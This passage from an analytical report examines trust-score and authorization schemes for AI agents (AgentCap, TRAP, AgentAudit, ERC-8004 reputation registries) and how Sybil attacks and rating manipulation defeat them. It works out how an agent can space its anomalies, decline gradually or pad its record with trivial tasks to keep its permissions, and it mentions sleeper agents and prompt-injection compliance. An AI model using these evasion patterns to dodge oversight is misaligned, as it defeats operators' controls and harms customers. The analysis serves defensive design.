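In the bank example, a suspicious fingerprint raised the chance of a thief to 1 in 100. Asking for confirmation in 100 such sessions would briefly inconvenience about 99 honest customers and might stop one thief, while closing all 100 accounts would harm those customers far more. The bank should send the request to something the thief is unlikely to control, such as the customer's phone, because the thief already has the password. A rate limit should apply to the session or the account, since limiting everything with the same fingerprint could slow down a million users because of one.

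A familiar fingerprint doesn't show who gave the instruction, so the bank needs a valid delegation or the customer's confirmation before it releases the 2,000 pounds. If the transfer is later found to be fraudulent, the fingerprint may help an investigator decide which operator to ask for records. The investigator would still need those records to show which instance made the transfer and on whose instructions.

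## How trust scores raise and lower an agent's permissions

A trust score sums up an agent's record in one number, and software widens or narrows the agent's permissions as that number changes. A bank may use such scores to let agents with good records do more by themselves, because customers will soon be annoyed if they must confirm every transfer. The evidence for trust scores comes mostly from prototypes and simulations, which can show how a score changes with an agent's record but not whether agents with high scores cause less harm.

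### The parts of a scoring policy

If the operator of the shopping service wants a score to control its agent, it has seven things to decide.

| Part | What the operator decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which events count | Completed orders, refused requests, alarms from a drift detector |
| Weights | How much each input counts | An alarm counts twice as much as a refused request |
| Starting value | The score of a new agent | 0.8 out of 1 |
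| Gain | How much good behaviour adds | 1% of the distance to the maximum |
| Loss | How much bad behaviour takes away | 30% of the score |
| Thresholds | Where permissions change | 0.8 and 0.3 |
| Permissions | What the agent may do at each level | Payments from 0.8, nothing below 0.3 |

Microsoft (2026) published an open-source toolkit that scores agents from 0 to 1,000 and sorts them into five tiers. A Japanese tutorial on using it with .NET, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, lists four levels of access. An agent gets full access from 900, standard operations from 700 and limited operations from 500, and below 500 it needs approval. Microsoft says the score also falls over time unless new good evidence arrives. This prevents an agent from keeping its permissions based on an old record, but an agent used only once a year could lose its permissions between uses.

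Rules for gain and loss differ a great deal. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a design for networks of agents, uses a moving average:

new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × latest result.

When ρ is 0.9, an agent's score falls from 0.9 to 0.81 if its latest result is 0. Good and bad results carry equal weight. If the score falls below a threshold, a program on a blockchain can blacklist the agent's key or confiscate its deposit.

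*DynaTrust* (2026) estimates a probability from the agent's good and bad actions, counting each bad one many times. In the simplest version of such a rule, the score is the number of good actions divided by the total. If one bad action counts as 50, it lowers the score of an agent with 50 good actions to 50/100, or 0.5, but that of an agent with 1,000 good actions only to 1,000/1,050, or about 0.95. DynaTrust is meant to stop "sleeper agents", which behave well until they attack. But unless the rule gives less weight to older actions, a sleeper agent could build up enough good actions to keep its score high after an attack.

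The operator must also decide whose score to lower when one agent starts another and the second misbehaves. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that counts a sub-agent's misbehaviour against the agent that triggered it. If a shopping agent starts a sub-agent to buy socks and it buys gift cards, the shopping agent loses trust too. Otherwise an agent could keep a clean record by passing its riskiest work to others.

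### What AgentCap's numbers imply

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a gate between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call the agent must obtain a short-lived token, and the gate issues one only if seven conditions hold. Two of them depend on a trust score t between 0 and 1, which changes as follows:

after a normal action: t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
after an anomaly: 0.7 × t

An anomaly is either a request the gate refuses or a completed action the operator's software flags. The score starts at 0.8. At that level, a normal action adds 0.002 and an anomaly subtracts 0.24, which is 120 times as much.

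Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second. After the third, the score is below 0.3, so the gate revokes all the agent's tokens and puts the agent in a sandbox, where it can't get new ones.

Recovery is slow. Each normal action shrinks the distance to 1 by one percent, so the number of actions n needed to get from 0.274 back to 0.8 has to satisfy

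0.726 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2,

which gives 129. An agent in the sandbox can't perform those actions, and Suresh and Gao describe no way out of it, so a person would presumably have to release the agent first. The actions needn't be demanding either. Looking up a balance 129 times would do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of this weakness in reputation systems generally, since an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

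Three anomalies in a row are the easy case. Suppose instead that an agent has one anomaly after every 100 normal actions. Let p be its score just before an anomaly. The anomaly reduces it to 0.7p, and the next 100 normal actions shrink the distance to 1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent, of what it was. Once the cycle has settled,

p = 1 − 0.366 × (1 − 0.7p),

so p is about 0.85 and the lowest score is about 0.60. Suresh and Gao don't print the threshold for write access, but since the agent loses it at 0.392 and not at 0.560, the threshold must lie between those values. The agent therefore never loses write access, however long it continues.

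The agent does lose some permissions each time it misbehaves. The sample banking policy requires a trust score of 0.8 to send money, and the agent needs about 70 normal actions to get back to that score. It can then make payments for the remaining 30 or so actions in the cycle. If it misbehaves at the end of each cycle, it can misuse a payment every time.

The gate also treats false alarms and real anomalies the same. An honest agent that the operator's detector wrongly flags once after every 100 normal actions gets the same scores as one that steals at that rate. The table shows what happens as evenly spaced anomalies, real or false, become more frequent.

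| Normal actions between anomalies | Range in which the score settles | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.85 | Keeps write access, can pay about 30% of the time |
| 49 | 0.48 to 0.68 | Can't pay, and may lose write access for part of each cycle |
| 19 | Falls below 0.3 | Goes into the sandbox at the seventh anomaly |

A detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of actions would therefore stop an honest agent from making payments, and one that wrongly flags 5 percent would shut it down after 140 actions. Refusals lower the score further because they count as anomalies. After one false alarm, a new agent has a score of 0.560. If it then tries to pay a bill, the gate refuses because the score is below 0.8, and the refusal cuts the score to 0.392. A second attempt puts the agent in the sandbox. A harness that automatically retries failed calls could make both attempts within seconds.

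Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of the rule, changing one number at a time. The agent went into the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and the gate never refused the one legitimate request in each trial. The recovery rate made no difference, whether it was 0.005 or 0.05, as one would expect if the anomalies came one after another and left the agent no time to recover. At a rate of 0.05, an agent could misbehave on every fifth action without its score ever settling below 0.30. The tests therefore show how fast the rule contains an obvious attacker, but very little about how it handles one that spaces out its anomalies.

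### Sudden and gradual decline

Patient misbehaviour also defeats a more elaborate policy. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), which combines three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

TRAP divides an agent's readiness score into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, with cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. It withdraws authority at once but restores it slowly. If readiness falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent drops straight to the level that matches its new score. To move up one level, it needs three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the top of its current level's range. Otherwise, its level stays the same.

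Suppose an agent has trust of 0.7, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.2. Its readiness is 0.535, which corresponds to level 3. If an attack changes these values to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 between one reading and the next, readiness falls to 0.24 and the agent drops to level 1 immediately. If the same decline takes ten readings, readiness falls by about 0.03 each time. No single fall exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3 even though its final readiness corresponds to level 1.

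To measure this effect, Shihab and colleagues generated 100 synthetic traces, each with 100 readings of the three measurements. Every trace has a stable period, a decline from reading 40 and a recovery from reading 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric policy, which needs three readings in a row to move in either direction, and with a policy that never changes the level. For the 20 readings between the start of the decline and the start of the recovery, the table gives the average number at which the agent had more authority than its readiness justified.

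| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric policy | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 readings | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 readings | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 readings | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP is far better than the alternatives when readiness falls suddenly, but no better than doing nothing when it falls gradually. The numbers for long declines are somewhat lower only because readiness takes longer to fall out of the agent's band. TRAP compares each reading with the one before, so it misses gradual declines for the same reason as a drift detector whose baseline moves every week. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to how low readiness is, but they haven't tested it.

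TRAP usually leaves an agent's level unchanged, so the agent's authority depends on its history as well as its current readiness. In one constructed example, two agents with the same readiness of 0.536 ended up at levels 0 and 3. An operator who looked only at the levels would think their readiness differed greatly.

The traces came from a random number generator, not a real agent, and the six levels grant no actual permissions. The failure under gradual decline follows from the rule, so it would also occur with real data whenever no single drop exceeded the limit. The advantage under sudden decline is less certain because real measurements may be much noisier. After a false drop of more than 0.10, a trustworthy agent would lose its authority as quickly as one that had really declined.

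### What a composite score hides

TRAP's readiness is a weighted sum, so a good value on one measurement can make up for a bad value on another. A single bad value can have less effect as a score combines more measurements. After the sudden decline, TRAP made 55.5 percent of its promotions while the trust measurement was still below 0.60.

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, score an agent's recorded run on ten measures from 0 to 100 and combine them into a Composite Trust Score. Instruction integrity (whether the user's request survived unaltered) and the correctness of the tools' output have a weight of 0.15 each. Four measures have 0.10, three have 0.08, including security, and the last has 0.06. An agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get

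100 − 0.08 × 100 = 92.

AgentAudit therefore caps the total score at 30 if security, execution integrity or faithfulness to the tools' output falls below 30. This is sensible because excellent planning can't make up for a complete lack of security in an agent that makes payments.

The cap covers only three of the ten measures. If an injected instruction replaced the user's request and instruction integrity fell to 0, the agent could still score 85 overall, as long as the attack didn't also lower its security score. The security score is an average over six kinds of attack, so an agent that fell for every indirect prompt injection (the kind hidden in web pages and emails) but resisted the other five kinds would score 85 for security and 98.8 overall.

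Averaging over tasks also hides failures. Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks, and GPT-5 got a mean score of 80.6. A bank that accepted any agent with a mean above 80 would accept GPT-5, even though its scores were capped at 30 on a jailbreak task and on an email task with a hidden instruction.

| Model | Mean trust score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 |
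| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 |

AgentAudit also puts each run into a category, and the categories don't always match the scores. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91, although AgentAudit classified the run as "unsafe compliance", meaning that the model understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 scored 30 on the same task, and AgentAudit classified its run as safe only because the model failed to understand the instruction. A permission threshold of 80 would have allowed Claude's run and blocked GPT-5's. The categories may also be wrong, since AgentAudit labeled both models' runs "unsafe compliance" on a trip-planning task that contained no attack.

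The ranking is weak evidence because each model attempted each task only once. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the runs, including its own, and came first. Nag and colleagues disclose this and describe the weights as defaults that still need calibration. AgentAudit produces its scores after a run ends and doesn't control permissions, so a bank would have to add its own thresholds.

Missing data can also raise a composite score. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, an open standard for rating agents, models and tools, divides the weighted sum of the source scores by the total weight of the sources that contributed. Suppose three equally weighted sources give 90, 90 and 30, for an average of 70. If the third stops reporting, the score rises to 90. In the standard's list of sources for models, parameter count has twice the weight of checks on the model's output, which may favour large models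 over reliable ones.

The alternative to averaging is to use the worst value as the score. Quadri's software does this for data, basing that part of an agent's risk score on the most sensitive type of data the agent handles, but it adds up the points for security features. With this method, good results elsewhere can't hide a failure, but the whole score depends on the measurement most likely to produce false alarms.

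### The scores that companies sell

The identity-verification company Shufti gives every agent a trust score as part of its Know Your Agent product. According to Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions*, the product recognises known agents by name and assesses unfamiliar ones by their behaviour. The credit-reporting company Experian is developing a registry of scores that change with an agent's behaviour, as part of a scheme with Visa, Cloudflare and Skyfire. The Paypers reported no release date.

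Neither company appears to have published any validation of its score. The two reports give no error rates and don't explain how the companies turn behaviour into a number. Shufti's product also has other controls, which a bank could find useful even if the score were worthless. The customer sets a mandate with limits and an expiry date, and any action that is outside the mandate or too risky requires a selfie from the person who authorised the agent.

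Quadri has published a test in which the software detected 89 percent of 1,200 attack probes. The test measured whether the software detects attacks, not whether a low score predicts later harm. Cleanlab's *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures* also reports test results, but the company's score rates single responses rather than an agent's record, so that an operator can hold back a doubtful answer.

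To validate a score for agents, a vendor would have to follow agents with different scores for some months and check whether the low scorers caused more harm. It would also have to show that the score worked better than something simpler, such as a fixed spending limit. This takes a lot of data. If one session in 10,000 causes harm, a vendor needs about 100,000 sessions to expect ten harmful ones, and those ten would be spread across the different scores. Independent testers also lack settled rules. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), from an association that sets standards for testing security software, were still a proposed draft in June 2026.

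### Scoring the agent or authorising the action

Some researchers doubt that an agent's record should decide its permissions. They would rather judge each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone authorized it.

The case for using trust starts from a real weakness of fixed permissions. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, give this example and argue that permissions should follow the agent's condition at the time. They propose calculating

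safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) / risk of the action.

The agent may act if the margin is high, a person has to confirm if it is middling, and the system refuses if it is low. Suppose the two trust values are 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.72, and the thresholds are 1 and 2. A search with a risk of 0.2 has a margin of 0.72 / 0.2 = 3.6 and goes ahead. An order for shoes with a risk of 0.5 has a margin of 1.44, so the customer has to confirm it. An order for gift cards with a risk of 0.9 has a margin of 0.8, so the system refuses it. Shi and colleagues' method therefore takes into account the action as well as the agent. Unlike a score built from past behaviour, their trust values also describe the current task, including the quality of what the agent has just read.

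The paper also includes a proof that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. This is a good reason to keep checking agents while they run, but a weak argument against fixed limits, because a payment system can refuse a £300 order without predicting it.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system checks each tool call and the agent's "passport" against a fixed set of rules, then returns allow, deny or escalate. It uses no language model, so the same inputs always produce the same result. It denies the call if the passport has expired or the rules are unavailable. The passport does include an "assurance level", which suggests that some facts about the agent should count.

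*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) argues against scores because they are hard for people to understand or audit. It proposes a few named states instead, such as normal, restricted, quarantined and reviewed, with fixed triggers for moving between them. An operator can more easily explain to a customer that an agent was quarantined for repeated forbidden requests than why its score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Like scores, these states depend on the agent's record, which includes its forbidden requests, but they reflect it in a coarser form.

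AgentCap combines both approaches, and its results give some support to checking actions. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.6 to 5.1 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. The gate refuses a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text, such as a web page, regardless of the agent's trust score. None of Suresh and Gao's five controlled scenarios isolates the score, so its contribution is unknown. The gate also blocked some legitimate work. Without any attack, the agents' task completion rate was 3 to 12 percentage points lower across the two benchmarks.

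The main weakness of a trust score based on past behavior is that it reacts late. An agent can have a perfect record when it opens its first malicious page, and the score can limit its actions only after the first detected anomaly. Checking each action against rules can stop the first harmful one, but only if the rules describe it. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used details the policy didn't protect.

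Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, offer a compromise. When the customer authorises the agent, the system fixes a ceiling, a list of the effects that the agent may ever cause under that authorisation. The record can raise or lower the agent's authority below the ceiling but never move the ceiling itself. If B is the ceiling and the software proposes a set of permissions, the agent gets only the part that both contain:

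active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B.

Suppose the customer allows an agent to buy running gear for up to 200 pounds. The operator might limit a new agent to 50 pounds and raise the limit to 200 after a hundred orders without problems. An agent that behaved well in order to attack later could then take at most 200 pounds, and it couldn't buy gift cards.

Zhang and Zhang fix the ceiling because an agent often produces the evidence in its own favour. It completes the tasks, passes the tests and fills the log from which the software calculates its score. If good results could raise the ceiling, the agent would partly control its own limits. Zhang and Zhang accept that such results are useful signs of reliability and can reduce the expected damage. But lowering the worst case requires evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a fresh signature from the customer or a test by an independent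 evaluator.

They also separate how large a permission is from whether it still applies. If the operator replaces the model, the authorisation may lapse even if the new model asks for nothing above the ceiling. An agent whose task changes from comparing shoes to ordering them needs more authority, and its good record at comparing gives little evidence of how it will order.

Their proof that no effect can exceed the ceiling assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action, and that no action does more than the monitor predicts. They haven't built or tested the system. An operator can still use the ceiling as a practical limit, which should be no higher than the loss the customer could bear if an agent with a perfect score turned out to be hijacked.

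### Passing a score to another company

A score may be more useful inside the company that calculates it than outside. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an assistant that is looking for a flat for its user and hands part of the job to a letting agency's agent. The assistant's system has estimated how likely an action is to match what the user wanted. It could send the agency's agent that estimate, but the conversation the estimate is based on stays with the assistant's company.

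The agency can accept the score without checking it. It can try to make its own estimate, which may be impossible without the conversation. Or it can ask for the conversation and receive private information it has no legitimate reason to see. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than none if the agency trusts it unchecked, because the score looks like evidence, whereas without one the agency would at least know it had to judge for itself.

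That argument concerns confidence in a single action, but scores for an agent's whole record have a similar problem. If an agent completes 100 normal actions and then has one anomaly, its score depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| AgentCap, starting from 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Moving average with ρ at 0.9, starting from 1 | 0.90 |
| Share of normal actions | 0.99 |

A shop that required a score of at least 0.7 would reject the agent under the first rule and accept it under the other two, even though the agent's behavior was the same in each case. The companies may also disagree about what counts as an anomaly.

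Several projects plan to share agents' trust scores. Experian's registry would serve a network of companies, and Microsoft's sample code requires a score of at least 700 before one agent deals with another. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, an early Internet-Draft by Hood, attaches a score to an agent's identity so that gateways and other agents can act on it.

Bhatia and Neuman conjecture that a trust score can't be meaningfully transferred. They would accept a score that came with a cryptographic summary of the evidence, but they don't know whether such a summary could include enough information without revealing too much. They also want every agent to have a lasting record that gets worse whenever someone has to undo the agent's work, even if the repair is complete. Otherwise, developers might let agents guess more often because mistakes had become easy to fix.

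*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes sharing the evidence behind an agent's trust score. The score aggregates signed records of the agent's dealings with others, so another party can recompute it. In the example above, the shop could apply its own rule to the 101 actions instead of depending on someone else's formula, but it would still have to rely on whoever signed the records to have described those actions honestly. The records might also reveal what the agent's earlier customers had bought. The proposal doesn't base permission on the score alone; a sample authorisation for a shopping agent also limits the value of each order, the number of orders and the hours in which the agent may place them.

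## Reputation between strangers, in theory and in a public registry

A shop that has never dealt with an agent could check reports from the agent's earlier customers. But one fraudster can post a hundred favorable reports under a hundred names. Security researchers call creating many false identities to gain influence a Sybil attack. A fraudster can also take a new name to escape a bad record. Three theoretical results describe how far a reputation system can resist these tricks. Since January 2026, a public registry of agents has also let researchers see what happens in practice.

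### One party with many names

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network could tell that two strangers are two separate parties. His model helps the defender by assuming that every message arrives and the cryptography works, but it includes no authority that vouches for identities. The defender therefore has to test each identity directly or accept identities that others vouch for.

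In a direct test, two identities can prove they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone. If the shop sends every agent a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a full minute, a fraudster with 50 times as much computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 agents. The shop also has to test all agents at once, because if it tests them as they arrive, a fraudster with one ordinary computer can register one agent a minute, or 1,440 a day.

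Vouching adds further weaknesses. If the shop accepts any agent that five accepted agents vouch for, a fraudster who gets five identities through the test can vouch for as many more as he likes. He can also exploit timing if 100 honest agents run their tests at different times and only ten need to vouch for a name. With one ordinary computer, he can show a different name to each group of ten and get all ten names accepted.

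Douceur concludes that strangers can establish distinct identities without an authority only if they all have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and each identity needs more parties to vouch for it than there are dishonest parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. An authority helps only if it limits how many identities each party gets. A web address or a blockchain account costs very little, so a valid signature from one doesn't show that its holder is a separate party.

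### Why newcomers pay for discarded names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies fraudsters who start again under a new name. In its model, members of a large population meet repeatedly in random pairs, and players join and leave over time. In each meeting, a player gains by cheating, but both players do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, and anyone can take a new name for free. Players occasionally cheat by mistake.

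Suppose an established selling agent earns 2 pounds per order and has one chance to keep a 30-pound payment without delivering. If it can then return under a new name and still earn 2 pounds per order, cheating is profitable. Starting again must cost at least 30 pounds to deter this. Honest newcomers have to bear that cost too, because the market can't tell them from returning cheats. If customers trust newcomers only with small purchases that earn 50 pence each, a newcomer earns 1.50 pounds less per order than an established seller, which adds up to 30 pounds after 20 orders. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and prove that no stable pattern of behaviour can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay them.

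The result depends on players occasionally making mistakes. If they never did, they could welcome newcomers and threaten to stop if anyone ever cheated. Nobody would cheat, so they would never have to carry out the threat. In a large population where players make mistakes, somebody cheats in almost every round, so the same threat would leave newcomers distrusted nearly all the time.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. An entry fee of 30 pounds would let customers trust newcomers immediately, but would keep out anyone who expected to earn less than that. Or an issuer could give each person one free name that they can't replace, using cryptography so that it doesn't learn which name belongs to whom. A cheat then couldn't return under a new name, so customers would have less reason to distrust newcomers. But this requires the kind of authority that Douceur's model lacks, and it would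 also prevent an honest seller from starting again after a hijacker had ruined their record.

### Which scores resist false names

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman's *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) represents reputation as a network in which each link shows how much one agent trusts another. It proves that an agent can gain from creating extra identities under any symmetric scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on who the agents are, as with an average of everyone's ratings.

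In the proof, a fraudster copies the whole network, creating a fake identity for every agent and reproducing every link. A symmetric rule can't distinguish the copy from the original, so it must give the fake version of the top agent the same score as the real one.

Rules that resist this attack score agents from a particular point of view, such as that of the shop or an agent it already trusts. One such rule treats trust like water in pipes. Each link can carry a limited amount, and an agent's score is the most that can flow to it from the shop. Suppose honest agents trust the fraudster with 20 pounds in total. Every path from the shop to a fake identity crosses the links from honest agents to the fraudster, so no fake can score above 20, however highly the fakes rate one another.

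This rule limits each identity's score but not their total. If the shop lets every agent receive payments up to its score in pounds, a thousand fake agents, each with a score of 20, could together receive 20,000 pounds.

A fraudster can also use false names to overtake a rival. Suppose the fraudster has a score of 20 and the rival has 25, of which 10 flows through the fraudster. If the fraudster splits himself into two unlinked identities, one that receives trust and one that gives it, the rival's score drops to 15, below the fraudster's 20. A rule that counts only the strongest single path prevents this. If the rival's best path runs through the fraudster, the rival can't have the higher score, and if it doesn't, the fraudster can't weaken it. But the rule ignores all the evidence on the other paths.

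### Three registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone can register an agent by paying a transaction fee. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's three registries and measures two of them.

| Registry | What it holds | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent and a link to a file describing its services | Anyone |
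| Reputation | Scores with free-text labels, and optional links to evidence | Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators |
| Validation | Results of independent checks on an agent's work | Independent validators |

The validation registry is for the strongest evidence. A validator might repeat the agent's work with a deposit at stake, or supply a mathematical proof or a hardware attestation. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks by 13 May 2026, when their data ends.

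An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings are tied to the agent's number, so they stay with the token, and a fraudster could buy an agent that already has good ratings.

ERC-8004 has no official reputation score. A shop's software can select reviewers and ask for the average of their ratings. The specification warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and leaves other systems to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Selecting reviewers fits Cheng and Friedman's result, because the score then depends on who selects them. But Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers didn't yet exist.

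### What the registrations contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a total of 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

By these percentages, only about 12,000 agents, or 7 percent, had a valid file with an address where customers could reach a service. The abstract calls these services "live", but the researchers checked only for a listed address, not whether anything answered there, so the share of working agents may be lower.

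An empty registration may be a name someone reserved for later rather than part of a fraud. Some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Other registrations come from templates. The same description of a trading agent that works across several blockchains appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

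Registrations have continued to rise. A later version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 530,266 across 16 blockchains, with a cutoff of 1 September 2026. Registering is cheap and few of the earlier registrations listed a service, so the total is a poor measure of how many agents are in use.

### How little it costs to move a score

The reputation registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and reviewers record such different things, on such different scales, that an average has no clear meaning. On Base, 764 ratings exceeded 100, and 730 of those were amounts of revenue. Even reviewers who use the same label may use different scales. The label "reachable" is meant to take 1 for yes or 0 for no, but some reviewers entered values as high as 65.

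One extreme rating can also set the average to whatever a fraudster wants. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating that moves the average to a target t is

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings, averaging 99.9. The registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would reduce that average to zero.

A cap of 100 would stop this, but a fraudster could still add several perfect ratings. The number needed is

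n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two perfect ratings to reach an average of 90. Xiong and colleagues did this calculation for labels that appear to use a 0-to-100 scale. The median agent on each network needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and 68 to 88 percent of agents, depending on the network, needed five or fewer. The median transaction fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

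These costs apply to software that averages all reviewers, which the specification advises against. They also don't measure how much a fraudster could gain. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in about three months. That is 259 times the cost of a rating, but still a small reward for fraud. The true amounts may be higher, because the researchers left out payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments held in escrow until the agent finishes the job.

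Few reviewers offered evidence that they had used the agent they rated. On each network, at least 98.7 percent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made a payment of the type used by x402, a system that lets software pay for individual web requests. Those reviewers wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings.

### How the study flagged Sybils

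A new blockchain account needs some of the network's currency to pay transaction fees, and the public record shows which account sent the first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back through these first payments and flagged reviewers as Sybils when several led back to the same source. They also linked accounts across the three networks and excluded payments from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain).

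| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after cleaning | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the flagged groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain as independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73 percent of those ratings were exactly 70. The group wrote about three quarters of all the ratings on that network. On Base, the researchers also examined accounts first funded through a smart contract and traced 80 of them to one operator. Each of the 80 gave ten agents a perfect 100, and all but one of the accounts then did nothing more.

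But a shared funder is weaker evidence than such behaviour. Two strangers who withdraw coins from the same exchange may receive them from the same account, and the paper doesn't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that puts a little money in each new user's wallet would make all its users look like one party. Automated raters that a company runs openly would also look like one party, and many ratings on Base concern risk and trustworthiness, which software might assess routinely. Tracing funds several steps back and linking accounts across networks can catch careful fraudsters, but it also makes unrelated people more likely to be grouped together.

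The payment data gives a particular reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings included proof of payment, and 713 of them came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs are meaningless because reviewers can make them up, but their appendix reports that 669 of the 770 ratings pointed to real payments, nearly all through one marketplace's escrow account. So at least 612 ratings had both a real payment and a flagged reviewer. The data doesn't show whether these reviewers paid themselves or were real customers whose wallets the same platform had funded.

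The method can miss Sybils too. A fraudster can fund each account from a different source, or through a smart contract, as the operator on Base did. The true shares of Sybils could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged shares.

Flagged reviews affected scores differently on each blockchain. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, and by nearly 16 points for agents with a valid file and a listed service. That fits an attempt to promote agents that customers might hire. Flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed them on Base. Nearly every rated agent on Base that lacked a description file had ratings from flagged reviewers. Praising an agent that nobody can contact brings little benefit, so many of these ratings may come from indiscriminate automation.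 Xiong and colleagues didn't examine whether any customer lost money.

### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the plain average with a median and setting a fixed range for each label. These changes would keep a single extreme rating from distorting an agent's score, without burdening newcomers. Many false ratings could still distort it. Rated agents had only 2 to 7 ratings each on average, and three false ratings are enough to determine the median when an agent has two honest ones.

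They also suggest that the registry accept a rating only with proof of a real payment or task. Requiring the type of payment that x402 uses would have excluded at least 94.9 percent of the ratings on Base. A fraudster could still send a dollar from one of his accounts to another, leave a perfect rating and send the dollar back, paying only the fees. Honest newcomers would have to find a paying customer before they could get a rating, and an agent that works for free might never be rated. The public record would also show what each reviewer had bought.

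A stake makes false ratings more expensive. Each reviewer leaves a deposit and loses it if someone successfully disputes the rating. With a 20-dollar deposit, a hundred false reviewers would tie up 2,000 dollars instead of costing a few dollars in fees. But someone has to judge the disputes, which is difficult when the complaint is that an agent gave unhelpful advice. Few customers would risk 20 dollars to review a one-dollar purchase, so new sellers would probably wait longer for their first ratings. A seller's deposit works more like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. Honest sellers get it back, but they need the money up front.

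The registry could also limit each person's influence instead of each account's, for example by asking each reviewer for a personhood credential. A thousand accounts belonging to one person would then count as one reviewer. A fraudster would have to buy or rent other people's credentials, which costs more than opening accounts. If the seller's record were also tied to a person, the seller couldn't escape it by registering a new agent. But honest newcomers would have to pass an identity check, and some people lack the documents or don't want to share them.

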